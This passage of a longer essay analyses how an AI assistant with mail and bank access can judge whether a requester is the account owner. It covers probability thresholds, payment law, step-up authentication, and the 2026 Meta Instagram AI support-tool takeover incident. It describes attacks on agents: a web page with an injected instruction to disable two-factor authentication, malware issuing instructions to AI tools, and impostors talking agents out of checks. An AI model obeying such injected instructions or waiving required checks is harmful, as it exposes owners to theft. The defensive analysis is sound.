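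Of the three login levels described in the first section, the lowest is meant for services that show users no personal information, the middle one for services where users can view or change it, and the highest for users who have access to highly sensitive records or whose access could lead to a major incident. NIST also sets levels for proving identity when an account is opened, and its example of the middle one is a service where people can change where their pay is deposited.

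Because a level applies to a whole group of users, it has to suit the most harmful thing the group can do. Connecting the bank account to the firm's assistant would therefore raise the proof required of everyone who uses it, including someone who only wants a mail summary. The thresholds derived above would require less proof from that person. But NIST's approach doesn't require an estimate of the odds, and it fits services that check identity once, at login.

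It is unclear how well the levels suit an AI assistant. NIST says its guidelines don't explicitly address access to programming interfaces on a person's behalf, which is how an assistant usually gets into a mailbox or bank account.

*Risk-adaptive access control* is closer to the arithmetic for single requests. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), by Pau-Chen Cheng, Pankaj Rohatgi and colleagues, describes one version for classified information. The risk of showing someone a document is the value of the information multiplied by the probability that the person will leak it, which corresponds to L times p. The system grants access below one level of risk and denies it above another. In between, it grants access with safeguards, such as closer auditing or deducting the risk from a limited allowance.

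Other versions, including one that Robert McGraw of the US National Security Agency presented in 2009, also weigh how urgently the person needs the information. B accounts for this in the formulas, since refusing someone with an urgent need does more harm. These versions share the assistant's weakness, which is that the probabilities are usually estimates that nobody has compared with actual leaks.

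### Owners who stop reading the prompts

Frequent checks can annoy account owners so much that they leave or stop paying attention. Freeman and colleagues considered challenging every login but rejected the idea because a large share of legitimate users would be unwilling or unable to respond. NIST requires agencies to consider the same problem when they adjust their starting levels.

The firm's assistant wouldn't often need to ask for a check. At the assumed rates, 6,000 logins a year would lead to about six changes of recovery address and 30 payments to new payees, or about three checks a year for each of the twelve people. If the assistant also asked for a check before each of 3,000 mail summaries, those checks would cost the staff €1,500 in time and prevent an average of €5.40 in losses.

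The needless checks would also weaken the useful ones. People who approve dozens of prompts a week may approve an impostor's out of habit. In September 2022, Uber reported that an attacker with a contractor's password had repeatedly tried to log in, sending a prompt to the contractor's phone each time, until the contractor accepted one. If habit cut the share of impostors the firm stopped from 90% to 50%, the average loss per genuine payment request would rise from €25.50 to €125.50. Over 30 payments a year, that adds €3,000, twice the cost of the time spent on needless checks.

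So c should include each check's effect on the owner's attention as well as the minute it takes. The wording of the prompt matters too. A bookkeeper who is used to approving prompts may still stop at one that shows a €50,000 payment to an unfamiliar payee. For online payments, EU rules already require the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

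## Whether a login counts as proof

At the assumed rate of 1 impostor in 10,000 logins, a successful login makes it 99.99% probable that the requester is the owner. The login doesn't prove this, because a thief with the password would also have logged in successfully. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of this kind can justify a verdict. Payment law has rules for cases where a bank has a record of a correct login but the customer denies making the payment.

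### The gatecrasher and the thief

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. Nobody issued tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organiser picks one spectator and sues for the price of admission. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, and in a civil case the claimant normally has to show only that a claim is more probable than not. By that standard the organiser should win, and could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people think something is wrong with this result.

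Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the difference lies in whether the evidence is causally connected to the fact it is meant to prove. In her example, a taxi causes an accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. A witness's report that the taxi was red is better evidence than Red Cab's share of the town's taxis, even if the witness is sometimes wrong, because the taxi's colour helps to cause the report, while the share has no such connection with this accident.

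Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a similar case, with an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable at recognising a company's buses. Courts accept such a witness but are suspicious of a bare statistic that makes the same conclusion equally probable. The paper explains the difference by a condition called *sensitivity*:

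**A person's belief that p is sensitive if, had p been false, that person would most probably not have believed p.**

If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness probably would not have named this company, but its share of the buses would have been the same.

The agent believes that the person making the request is the account owner. If the requester were instead a thief with the password or a copied session token, the session would look the same and the agent would still believe this, so its belief is insensitive to that possibility.

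A login is still better evidence than the attendance figures at the rodeo. When the owner logs in, their typing causes the login, which is the kind of connection Thomson wanted, and a stranger who was guessing would almost certainly have failed. But most impostors an agent meets have stolen the password, so a correct password does little to rule them out. The base rate is like the attendance figures because it is 1 in 10,000 whoever is typing.

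A defender of the login could reply that the agent's belief that the owner has just asked for something is usually sensitive. On most days, if the owner hadn't made the request, nobody would have, and the agent wouldn't have formed the belief. This is a fair point about sensitivity, which depends on what we imagine happening if the owner hadn't asked. But it is little help to an agent that already has a request and has to work out who sent it.

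### Acting without knowing

The main reply to the sensitivity argument is that acting under uncertainty requires only an adequate probability. Someone with one ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery has a 99.99% chance of losing, the same as the agent's chance of dealing with the owner. Most of us would say that the ticket holder doesn't know before the draw that the ticket will lose. The holder can still work out that the ticket is worth about 50 cents if there is a single prize of €5,000.

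An agent can likewise weigh the odds of an impostor against the possible losses without settling whether it "knows" who is asking, or whether such knowledge depends on the stakes. If the agent required a sensitive belief before every mail summary, the firm in the running example would spend far more on checks than the checks saved.

Enoch and colleagues accept much of this reply. They use sensitivity to explain why we distrust statistical evidence, but they don't think a court should value knowledge for its own sake, an attitude they call "knowledge-fetishism" in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* A court that did so might have to reject more accurate evidence and make more mistakes.

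Their defence of the courts rests on incentives instead. If a verdict depends on how many other people climbed the fence, a spectator can't change it by buying a ticket, so the threat of a lawsuit gives that spectator no reason to buy one. *Sense and "Sensitivity"* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015) develops both the epistemic and the practical parts of this argument. The practical part also applies to online accounts. If a bank could charge customers for every payment made with the right password, careful customers would have no way to clear themselves, and the bank would have less reason to improve its login.

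Sensitivity is still useful for choosing a check, because a good check is one that a thief would probably fail. Asking for the same password again stops almost nobody who has stolen it, so *d* (the share of impostors stopped) in the previous section's formulas is close to zero, and the check isn't worth even €0.50.

### Article 72 and its successor

EU law separates *authentication* (the credentials were verified) from *authorisation* (the payer consented). If a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive (2015) requires the bank to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Even then, under the article, the recorded use of a card or online banking login is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove either that the payer authorised the payment or that the payer was fraudulent or grossly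 negligent.

The words "not necessarily" in Article 72 allow a court to find the record convincing in a particular case. Article 61 also lets a bank and a customer who isn't a consumer agree that Article 72 won't apply, so the firm with the AI assistant should check its contract before relying on Article 72.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a ruling of 15 October on refunds for unauthorised payments. A customer of a Polish bank was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief used them to transfer about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day even if it suspects gross negligence. It can then try to recover the money from the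 customer, but it has to prove the negligence. The bank can withhold the immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

The directive's successor, the Payment Services Regulation, is not yet law. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December and that the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of its rules apply 21 months after it enters into force, so they can't take effect before September 2028.

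The new text requires stronger proof from banks. The Council of the EU's version expressly treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party made it with fraudulently obtained credentials. The bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorised, whereas the directive requires it to prove authentication. Even strong customer authentication, which uses two kinds of proof, may not be enough. Before deciding against customers, the bank must ask them what happened, and it can't treat silence alone as an admission. If the payment went through a separate payment initiation service, that company must prove authorisation for its own part of the process. This could matter to an AI assistant's provider if it is licensed to offer such a service.

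The new text would allow a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence to withhold a refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates. The October ruling forbids this under the present directive.

The regulation would also make banks refund some payments that customers made themselves. If a fraudster impersonates the consumer's own bank through a channel that appears to belong to it and persuades the consumer to pay, the bank would normally have to refund the full amount, provided the consumer promptly notifies the bank and reports the fraud to the police. According to The Portugal Brief, someone who pays a fraudster posing as a relative or a courier doesn't get this protection. The account owner made the request in all these cases, so the requester's identity doesn't explain why only some payments are refunded.

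### A transfer of €235,000

In *Missbrauch des Online-Bankings* (2016), a case about the misuse of online banking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) considered how much a correct login proves. In July 2011 a savings bank was having computer trouble and mistakenly credited a company's account with about €239,000. At 11.25 on a Friday night, somebody used the managing director's PIN to check the balances. Four minutes later, somebody entered a transfer of €235,000 to a lawyer's account. The bank texted a one-time code to the company's registered phone, and somebody used it to release the payment.

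The transfer went out on Monday morning, just as the bank was reversing its own mistake, and left the account overdrawn. The bank sued the company for €236,422. The company replied that its director had been on holiday and left the phone with an employee, who took the text for spam and dismissed it. The lawyer claimed to have had written instructions from the director, but otherwise invoked professional secrecy.

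Two lower courts found for the bank. They treated the correct PIN and code as *prima facie evidence*, which in German law means that a judge may infer a fact from the way things typically happen, unless the other side shows a serious possibility that this case was different. The BGH allowed such an inference in principle, but only if the bank shows that its security system was practically impossible to defeat by the standards of the time, and was properly used and working in that case.

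Büth (2018), in *Germany; evidentiary principles regarding disputed payment orders in online banking*, reports that the BGH expected such a system to remain secure even if the customer's device was compromised, and to keep outsiders from accessing the route the code travels. The court also expected the code to be tied to one transaction, and the customer to be able to see the complete, unaltered transaction before releasing it.

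Customers don't have to explain how a thief got past the system, which they usually can't know. They can rely on facts outside the system, such as the director's holiday. The BGH sent the case back because the lower courts had examined neither the system's security nor the company's account of events. In 2017 the appeal court ruled for the company. The bank had since updated its system and could no longer reconstruct how it had worked in 2011, so nobody could establish whether it had been secure enough.

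The company therefore won without a finding that the system was insecure. The bank had to prove that it was secure and couldn't.

A bank might make the weaker argument that the customer either made the payment or was grossly negligent with the credentials. The BGH rejected any general presumption of gross negligence, and in 2018 the same appeal court also rejected this either-or argument, according to *Zur Verteilung des Haftungsrisikos beim Online-Banking*, a commentary on who bears the risk. These rulings fit the attacks described earlier, since relay kits and infostealers can succeed against an owner who was only slightly careless.

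Customers sometimes lose, as in a case the BGH (2026) decided in March. The bank's records showed two temporary limit increases and four instant transfers totaling €39,454 from a tradesman's business account, all using codes from a card reader. The first court heard testimony from the tradesman's wife, who handled the payments, and ruled for him. The appeal court heard her and a bank employee and ruled for the bank, and the BGH dismissed the tradesman's appeal. The courts would have had no reason to hear witnesses if the login record had settled the matter.

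### American consumers and businesses

Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, if a consumer disputes an electronic payment, the bank must prove that the consumer authorised it or that the conditions for making the consumer pay part of the loss are met. Consumers who report a stolen card or code within two business days lose at most $50, and those who report it later usually lose at most $500. Their liability is unlimited only for transfers that prompt reporting would have prevented and that happen more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised one.

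Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card. Congress could have made careless consumers pay more, as the EU does for gross negligence. US and EU law therefore divide the loss differently even when everyone agrees that a thief made the payment.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs wire transfers by businesses. A bank that accepts a payment order from an impostor must normally return the money. But if the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, the order can bind the customer "whether or not authorized". This applies only if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's written instructions. The customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the impostor didn't get in through its staff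 or anything else it controlled, which is hard to do after a malware infection.

Whether a procedure is reasonable depends partly on the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments. A 2022 revision adds that requiring a payment order to come from a known email address, network address or phone number is not by itself a security procedure. Each state has to adopt the revision before it applies there.

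*Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) concerned thefts from a small building company in Maine. Over a week in May 2009, thieves used the company's correct password and answers to its security questions to send out $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, leaving a loss of about $345,000. The thieves used an unfamiliar device and network address and paid people whom Patco had never paid. Patco's largest earlier payment through the bank's system had been under $37,000. The bank's software gave the first theft a risk score of 790, while Patco's own payments had never scored above 214. Nobody at the bank reviewed the warnings.

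A federal appeals court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. The bank had also set its software to ask the security questions for every payment over $1, which gave malware on a customer's computer many chances to record the answers. The court sent the remaining issues back to the lower court and suggested a settlement, and the bank later agreed to repay the $345,000 with interest.

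*Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014) had the opposite outcome. A thief used malware to get the login details from a computer at Choice, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales. The thief also imitated the computer and its network address, then sent $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had offered a system in which a second employee had to approve each transfer, but Choice had declined it twice and signed a waiver. Another federal appeals court found the bank's procedure reasonable and left Choice with the loss.

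In both cases the courts accepted that an impostor had sent the money with valid credentials. Patco's bank paid because it had ignored its own warnings, while Choice paid because it had turned down a reasonable protection.

### Whose signature it is

Contract law focuses more directly on who acted. Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), in force in every state except New York, an electronic signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party relying on the signature can show this "in any manner", including through evidence of how well a security procedure works. A login is therefore one way to prove who signed, and its weight depends on what else that party can show.

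In two California cases, the outcome depended on whether the employer explained how a login tied a signature to one person. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), an employer produced an arbitration agreement with an employee's name and an electronic date stamp. The employee didn't remember signing it. The employer mentioned unique logins but didn't explain why only he could have put his name there, and the court refused to enforce the agreement. In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the employer explained that a doctor had received a private username and password, had to choose a new password, and could have signed only after logging in with it. The court found this enough to authenticate his signature.

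### Who acted and who pays

A court usually considers a login only after somebody has denied using it. Suppose impostors make 100 of a million payments, and the account owners dispute 90 of those. The owners also dispute 20 of their own payments, because they have forgotten them or are lying. Impostors then made about 82% of the 110 disputed payments, compared with 0.01% of all payments. A login that isn't enough evidence in court can therefore be enough for an agent to summarise the mail, because nobody has denied using it.

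The agent can weigh a login as the courts do, by considering how a thief could have defeated it and facts outside the login record. For example, an assistant that can see the calendar may know that the director is on holiday. That isn't conclusive, since directors do make payments while they're away, but the BGH told the lower courts to consider facts of this kind.

Many online services have terms that make customers responsible for everything that happens under their login. Such a clause may decide who bears a loss, but it is no evidence about who is asking, because it applies equally to the owner's requests and a thief's.

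A right to a refund doesn't reduce the total loss either. Suppose the €50,000 belonged to a consumer who would lose only €50 because the bank had to cover the rest. An agent that counted only the consumer's share would set *L* at €50, which raises the action threshold to 0.5 / (0.9 × 50), or about 0.011. At odds of 0.005, it would send the €50,000 without a check. The average loss would still be €250, but the bank would bear nearly all of it.

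Courts also have to decide cases when the evidence has disappeared, and the burden of proof then determines who loses. An agent that is unsure before a payment can still ask for more evidence or wait. It has more reason to do so when the possible harm isn't a payment, because a refund can't undo an impostor's reading of a mailbox full of customers' details.

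## Which checks belong to the login system and which to the agent

The firm's assistant can get more evidence about who is requesting the €50,000 payment by questioning the requester in the chat or by having a login system require fresh proof of identity. Which checks belong to the assistant and which to the login system depends on what information each has.

### What each side can observe

The payment depends on two logins, one to the assistant this morning and one to the bank in September, which connected the bank to the assistant. The assistant's provider has a record of this morning's device, network address and login method, and can compare them with the firm's earlier logins. The bank usually has no such record, because it receives the payment order from the provider's servers, which have the same network addresses whether the owner or a thief is typing.

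The agent has only the login details that the application around it passes on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says a model inside another developer's application can't even tell whether there is a user separate from the developer. But the agent can read the request, the earlier conversation and the firm's mail. The table shows what information the login system and the agent usually have.

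| Information | Assistant's login system | Agent | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's device and network | Yes | Only if passed on | No |
| Time and method of this morning's login | Yes | Only if passed on | No |
| The request and the conversation | No | Yes | No |
| Mail, calendar and files | No | Yes | No |
| Amount, payee and past payments | No | Yes | Yes |

Agents can also make the login system's evidence less reliable. In *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), members of the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, report that people often give agents their own passwords and session cookies. The logs then don't show whether the person or the agent did something. Software that looks for hijacked accounts also relies on each credential being used by one person with fairly steady habits. An assistant that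 reads 2,000 messages at three in the morning looks like a thief to this software, and once the software has learned to treat that as normal, it can't distinguish a thief who does the same. The Foundation's main recommendation is to give each agent its own credential, linked to the person it works for.

### How login details reach the agent's tools

*OpenID Connect* is a standard for reporting a user's login from one service to another. The login server sends the application a signed statement, called an ID token, which can include the time of the login (auth_time) and a label for the kind of proof the user gave (acr). An assistant's provider could copy both into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can take into account, for example, that the login is 31 days old and used only a password. The provider has to put this information where the requester can't write, or an impostor could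 type that a passkey login took place a minute ago.

The access token that the assistant presents to the bank can carry the same two fields, but they are meant for the bank's server to read. In *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, Bertocci and Campbell (2023) tell applications not to look inside access tokens, because the format may change or be unreadable to them. The assistant learns only whether the bank accepted the request. Renewing a token doesn't change either field, so a token renewed this morning still carries the September login time.

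Bertocci and Campbell's protocol lets a server demand a step-up check. Suppose the bank requires a passkey login within the last 300 seconds before it pays anyone new. The €50,000 request would then go through these steps:

1. The assistant sends the payment order to the bank, together with its access token.
2. The bank's payment server finds that the login behind the token dates from September. It rejects the order with an error code for insufficient authentication and states the two requirements, a passkey and a maximum age of 300 seconds.
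3. The assistant's application opens the bank's login page in the requester's browser and passes both requirements to the bank's login server.
4. The requester logs in with the passkey, and the login server issues a new access token with the new time and method.
5. The assistant sends the order again with the new token.
6. The payment server checks the new fields and makes the payment.

A thief who has copied the firm's session with the assistant fails at step 4, because the thief has no passkey for the bank. If the bank had asked only for a recent login, a thief who had also phished the bank password could have passed. Bertocci and Campbell recommend that the login server report a failure when the requester can't provide the required proof. If it issued a weaker token instead, the payment server would reject that too, and the assistant could get stuck repeating the same request.

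The protocol doesn't specify when a server should ask for more proof. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shop that wants stronger proof for purchases above a price it calculates by its own method. The bank can set a rule like this because it knows the amount and the payee. But it can't account for a mail rule that the requester created ten minutes earlier to hide the bank's alerts, because only the assistant has that information.

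The new token may also permit too much. If the owner passes a check to make a genuine payment while a thief is using a copy of the same session, the thief may be able to send a second payment through the assistant before the 300 seconds are up. A token that works for only one payment would prevent this. Bertocci and Campbell describe a similar arrangement where the application keeps its old token for routine requests and uses a stronger, short-lived one for a single call.

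### Approval on a separate device

A fresh login doesn't show that the owner agreed to this particular payment. A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) comes closer. The assistant asks the login server to contact the owner on a registered phone, and the request can include a short message explaining what the owner is approving. The assistant can continue with other work until the answer arrives. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends CIBA for agents that may need approval hours after the user gave the original instruction.

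CIBA sends the question to the owner even if a thief is using the session. At step 3 of the earlier example, the thief would have seen the bank's login page and could have given up without the owner knowing. A prompt on the owner's phone for a payment they never requested also alerts them to a break-in.

The message is only as reliable as its source. An impostor may have told the assistant that the money is a routine payment to an old supplier, and if the assistant repeats this on the phone, it helps the impostor. The bank should fill in the amount and the payee from the payment order itself.

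South describes a related method for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connecting language models to tools. A tool's server can send the user to a trusted web page to enter a password or approve a payment, so neither the password nor the approval passes through the assistant's application. This keeps the owner's secrets from the agent, but the page opens in the requester's browser, so it doesn't reach an owner who is somewhere else.

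### Questions in the same session

An agent can ask "Are you sure you want to send €50,000?" without any new technology, but the answer is very weak evidence of who is typing. Suppose 99% of owners and all impostors say yes. The likelihood ratio for a yes is 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. For a payment from a familiar device, a yes therefore raises the odds of an impostor from 0.005 to 0.00505. If the requester instead passes a phone check that stops 90% of impostors, the odds fall from 0.005 to 0.0005.

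Questions about the firm's affairs aren't much better. An impostor with access to the mailbox can look up which supplier the firm paid last Tuesday, or ask the assistant to find it. If 90% of owners and 80% of such impostors answer correctly, a correct answer reduces the odds that the user is an impostor only from 0.005 to 0.0044. A wrong answer doubles the odds to 0.01, but most people who give one are still owners who have forgotten.

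An impostor can write "I've just approved it on my phone" as easily as the owner can, so the assistant should get the result of a check from the bank or the login server rather than from the user's message.

Asking the user to confirm in the chat helps catch mistakes. An owner who typed €50,000 instead of €5,000 will probably correct it. Asking also helps when a suspicious instruction comes from someone outside the session. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company web page, but an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant is supposed to ask the user whether to go ahead, which works because the user isn't the attacker. It wouldn't work if an impostor had taken over the user's session, because the impostor would be the one answering.

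### The case for leaving identity to the login system

One view is that an agent should treat anyone with a valid session as the account owner and leave doubts about identity to the login system. That system has better evidence, and its operators can test it against confirmed takeovers, as LinkedIn and Telenor did. An agent has no comparable record to check its suspicions against, so it could easily give too much weight to something like a change in writing style, which may only mean that a colleague is typing.

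Impostors can also persuade agents to accept them. The OpenID Foundation argues that a language model is by definition more fallible than ordinary program code, which gives the same answer to the same input every time. If an impostor has a 10% chance of persuading the agent in each conversation and can start a new one after every refusal, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Repeated attempts don't improve an impostor's chances against a fixed rule that requires a passkey.

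At odds of 0.005, an agent that voices suspicion about payments to new payees will direct it at 200 honest account owners for every impostor. People who travel, work at night or write in a second language would be suspected more often, because they are more likely to seem unlike themselves. A bank can avoid accusing anyone by asking everyone for a passkey when a payment is above a published limit.

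OpenAI divides the work roughly this way in one of its products. In September 2026 it added a feature that lets developers' agents use websites in a browser hosted by OpenAI. The developer's application is responsible for signing in and for approving access to websites.

These arguments are strong against letting an agent decide that a requester is the owner, but weaker against letting it ask for another check. An agent doesn't have to accuse anyone or be good at spotting impostors to send a prompt to the owner's phone. If a fixed rule requires the check anyway, an impostor gains nothing by persuading the agent that it is unnecessary.

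### The case for letting the agent raise a doubt

The other view starts from the information that the login system and the bank lack. A mail provider receives much the same technical request whether the assistant is fetching messages for a weekly summary or collecting every message about wire transfers. When the assistant creates a mail rule, the provider receives the words that trigger the rule, but not the conversation that explains its purpose. An agent that had handled all the requests in the Canadian payroll fraud would have been in the best position to connect them.

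A login system also does most of its checking at the start of the session, while the agent handles every request. If malware has copied the session token, the thief's requests may be the first sign of the theft.

No one can list every harmful request in advance, either. A rule about payments to new payees doesn't cover an email that persuades a customer to pay its next invoice into a different account. The assistant can send that email with its ordinary mail permission, and the customer's bank could stop the payment but the firm's own bank couldn't. A firm of a dozen people also probably has no one whose job is to write such rules.

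Good information in the security system is useful only if it leads to action. Nobody reviewed the warnings that Patco's bank had about the thefts. An agent that received such a warning could at least have held the payment until somebody looked at it.

The weakness of this view is that nobody has measured how well agents notice suspicious combinations in real accounts, or how often they would wrongly suspect owners. That is a reason to limit what an agent does when it is suspicious. It can impose a delay or a check, which only slightly inconveniences an owner, but it shouldn't lock the account.

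### A check the agent can add but not waive

The two views can be combined. Fixed rules require proof of identity for certain actions, such as changing the recovery address, registering a new authentication device or paying a new payee. The agent can ask for proof in other cases, but it can never waive a check that the rules require. An impostor who completely deceives the agent still faces all of the required checks.

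A made-up example shows why it matters whether the agent can add checks or waive them. Suppose the fixed rules require a check for 80% of impostors' harmful requests and the agent notices half of the rest, so that 90% are checked in total. If impostors learn to deceive the agent every time, the total drops to 80%. But if the agent could also waive the rules for owners with a good explanation, and impostors obtained a waiver 30% of the time, the rules would lead to a check for only 56% of harmful requests (0.8 × 0.7). The agent would then have to notice most of the others to make up the difference.

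This works only if the rules are outside the agent's control. An impostor can try to talk the agent out of an instruction such as "always ask for a passkey." South recommends a standard design in which one component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, intercepts each request and a separate service decides whether to allow it. The gateway would block the €50,000 payment until the login server confirmed the passkey, regardless of the agent's judgment. The agent's credential also shouldn't allow it to edit the rules or add a payee to the bank's trusted list, since either change would effectively waive the passkey check.

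The fixed rules lead to about 36 checks a year at the firm, or three per person. If the agent also asked for a check in 2% of the firm's 6,000 sessions, that would add 120, bringing the total to 13 per person. The lost time is worth only €60, but with more prompts, more people approve them out of habit. The provider should count how often the agent's checks stop somebody and, if they almost never do, restrict the agent's power to ask for them.

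The combination is hardest on an owner who can't pass the check. The bookkeeper whose phone and laptop have been stolen may have a good explanation, but the agent can't waive the check, even though it might be right to accept the explanation. The bookkeeper needs another route, such as approval from a colleague whose phone is already registered. A help desk is riskier, because criminals already talk their way past help desks. The rules can also exempt protective steps that are easy to undo. For example, the assistant could freeze all payments for a day without a check, because a freeze requested by an impostor could annoy the firm but would do much less harm than sending €50,000.

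### What current guidance covers

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added its main rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025, and the summary of the August 2026 revision lists no change to them. Under the rules, an agent and its user should agree on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The agent should prefer reversible actions, and it should ask before any potentially costly action if it is unclear where an instruction came from.

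OpenAI illustrates that last rule with pasted text and the altered web page. Applying the rule to a stolen session is an inference, but it seems fair because in each case the instruction may not be the user's own. The remedy would have to change, though. OpenAI tells the model to ask the user for confirmation, and in a stolen session the impostor would give it.

Other parts of the Model Spec fit the first view better. A message's authority depends on its label (system, developer or user), which is set by the application, not the model. An impostor who types into the owner's session therefore appears to get the owner's authority, although OpenAI doesn't say this explicitly. The model should also assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, but that default is about what the user wants and doesn't settle whether the user is the account owner.

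OpenAI also says that only the original user or developer can approve a change to the agreed limits. If the firm sets a limit of €1,000 and somebody later asks for €50,000 in the same chat, the model cannot tell from the chat alone whether that person set the limit. OpenAI suggests recording the limits in a structured form so that the platform can enforce them. The platform could then require a step-up check before anyone raises a limit.

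The OpenID Foundation relies more on the security system. It wants people to decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take and when it must stop for approval, and the authorisation system to enforce those decisions so that they aren't "merely advisory to the agent". It recommends CIBA for getting further approval from the user. For most tasks it wants tokens to expire within minutes, though its members have found agents using tokens that last four months. The Foundation maintains several of the standards it recommends, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, but the case for enforcing rules outside the model doesn't depend on which standard a company chooses.

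The Foundation also warns that asking users to approve each action fails when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions in a session, because people start to click "allow" without reading. OpenAI worries about the same problem with trivial confirmations. Neither objection applies much to three checks a year per person.

The Foundation was responding to NIST's request for public comments on the security of AI agents. It considers NIST's existing login guideline a useful basis but says the guideline was "written with human users in mind" and needs interpretation before it can apply to agents.

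The Foundation identifies shared agents as one gap in current standards. An agent may serve a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions, and the standards don't specify whose permissions apply. Sharing an agent also makes a login weaker evidence of who is asking. If the firm's staff share one channel with the assistant, the bookkeeper's passkey login that morning doesn't show who sent a payment request that arrives under a colleague's name. The assistant would need details of the sender's own login.

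## How AI agents have dealt with impostors

In spring 2026, impostors took over thousands of Instagram accounts after a check outside the control of Meta's AI support tool failed. In August 2025, malware on developers' computers sent instructions to the AI tools installed there, and some of the tools refused. Neither incident involved a mailbox or a bank account like the firm's, but in both, agents received requests from someone other than the owner.

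### Password resets at Instagram

Meta began rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March (Meta, 2026). The assistant answered questions and could carry out some requests itself, such as resetting a password or changing profile settings, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. In selected cases in the US and Canada, Meta had also started offering it to people who couldn't log in. According to *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (Engadget), the company had promised in December that the assistant would make account recovery "faster and simpler".

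Someone who is locked out hasn't logged in, so the assumed rate of 1 impostor in 10,000 logins doesn't apply. The service usually relies instead on whether they control the email account on file, where it sends the reset link.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, reports that when users asked the recovery tool for a password reset link, the system emailed it to whatever address they supplied. It should have compared that address with the one on the account and rejected the request if the two differed. Because it didn't, a requester could choose a new password for someone else's account and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

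The hackers' description differs slightly from Meta's. Krebs on Security (2026) reports on a video, posted on Telegram, in which the assistant links a new email address to the account and sends a one-time code there. Meta's letter mentions only a link sent to an email address not associated with the account. In both versions, the requester needed access to their own mailbox instead of the owner's. The video also appears to show the requester connecting from near the owner's home town, so a location check alone would probably have found nothing unusual.

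The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 people as affected, an average of about 460 a day. The daily numbers probably varied, since instructions were spreading on Telegram by the end of May.

That total may be too high. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that Meta counted accounts that had no two-factor authentication, had their passwords reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an outsider. Some of the people who reset those passwords may have been the owners. The total leaves out accounts where an impostor reset the password but couldn't get past the second factor.

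The hacked accounts reportedly included those of Sephora, the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force (404 Media, *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*). Hackers put pro-Iranian images on the last two. They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the hijackers could also read ordinary users' direct messages and get into their linked accounts.

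Even for an ordinary account, a check would have been worth its cost. Suppose losing the account costs its owner €100, and a check costs €0.50 and stops 90% of impostors, as it does for the firm. The action threshold is then 0.5 / (0.9 × 100), or about 0.0056. The tool should have asked for more proof if more than about one in 180 of the people who wanted a link sent to an unfamiliar address were impostors. Some owners do ask for this because they have lost their old mailbox, but a thief needs to make the same request.

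### The model or the tools behind it

Meta wrote in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". If that is right, the fault was in the software that was supposed to verify the address, and the model's judgment had little to do with it.

The repair is consistent with this explanation. Meta says that on the day it discovered the problem, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate again before anyone could use the accounts. It planned to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and was reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. None of the measures in the letter involves retraining the model or changing its instructions.

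Still, this is a company's description of its own failure, and the letter doesn't mention what the model could see. If the model received only the address the requester typed, it had nothing to compare that address with and good reason to assume the software would check it. If it could also see the address on file, it could have noticed the mismatch and declined.

The security researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs that chatbots, like human support staff, are eager to help and vulnerable to persuasion. That weakness is real, but by Meta's account no persuasion was needed here. An owner who mistyped an address would have triggered the same error.

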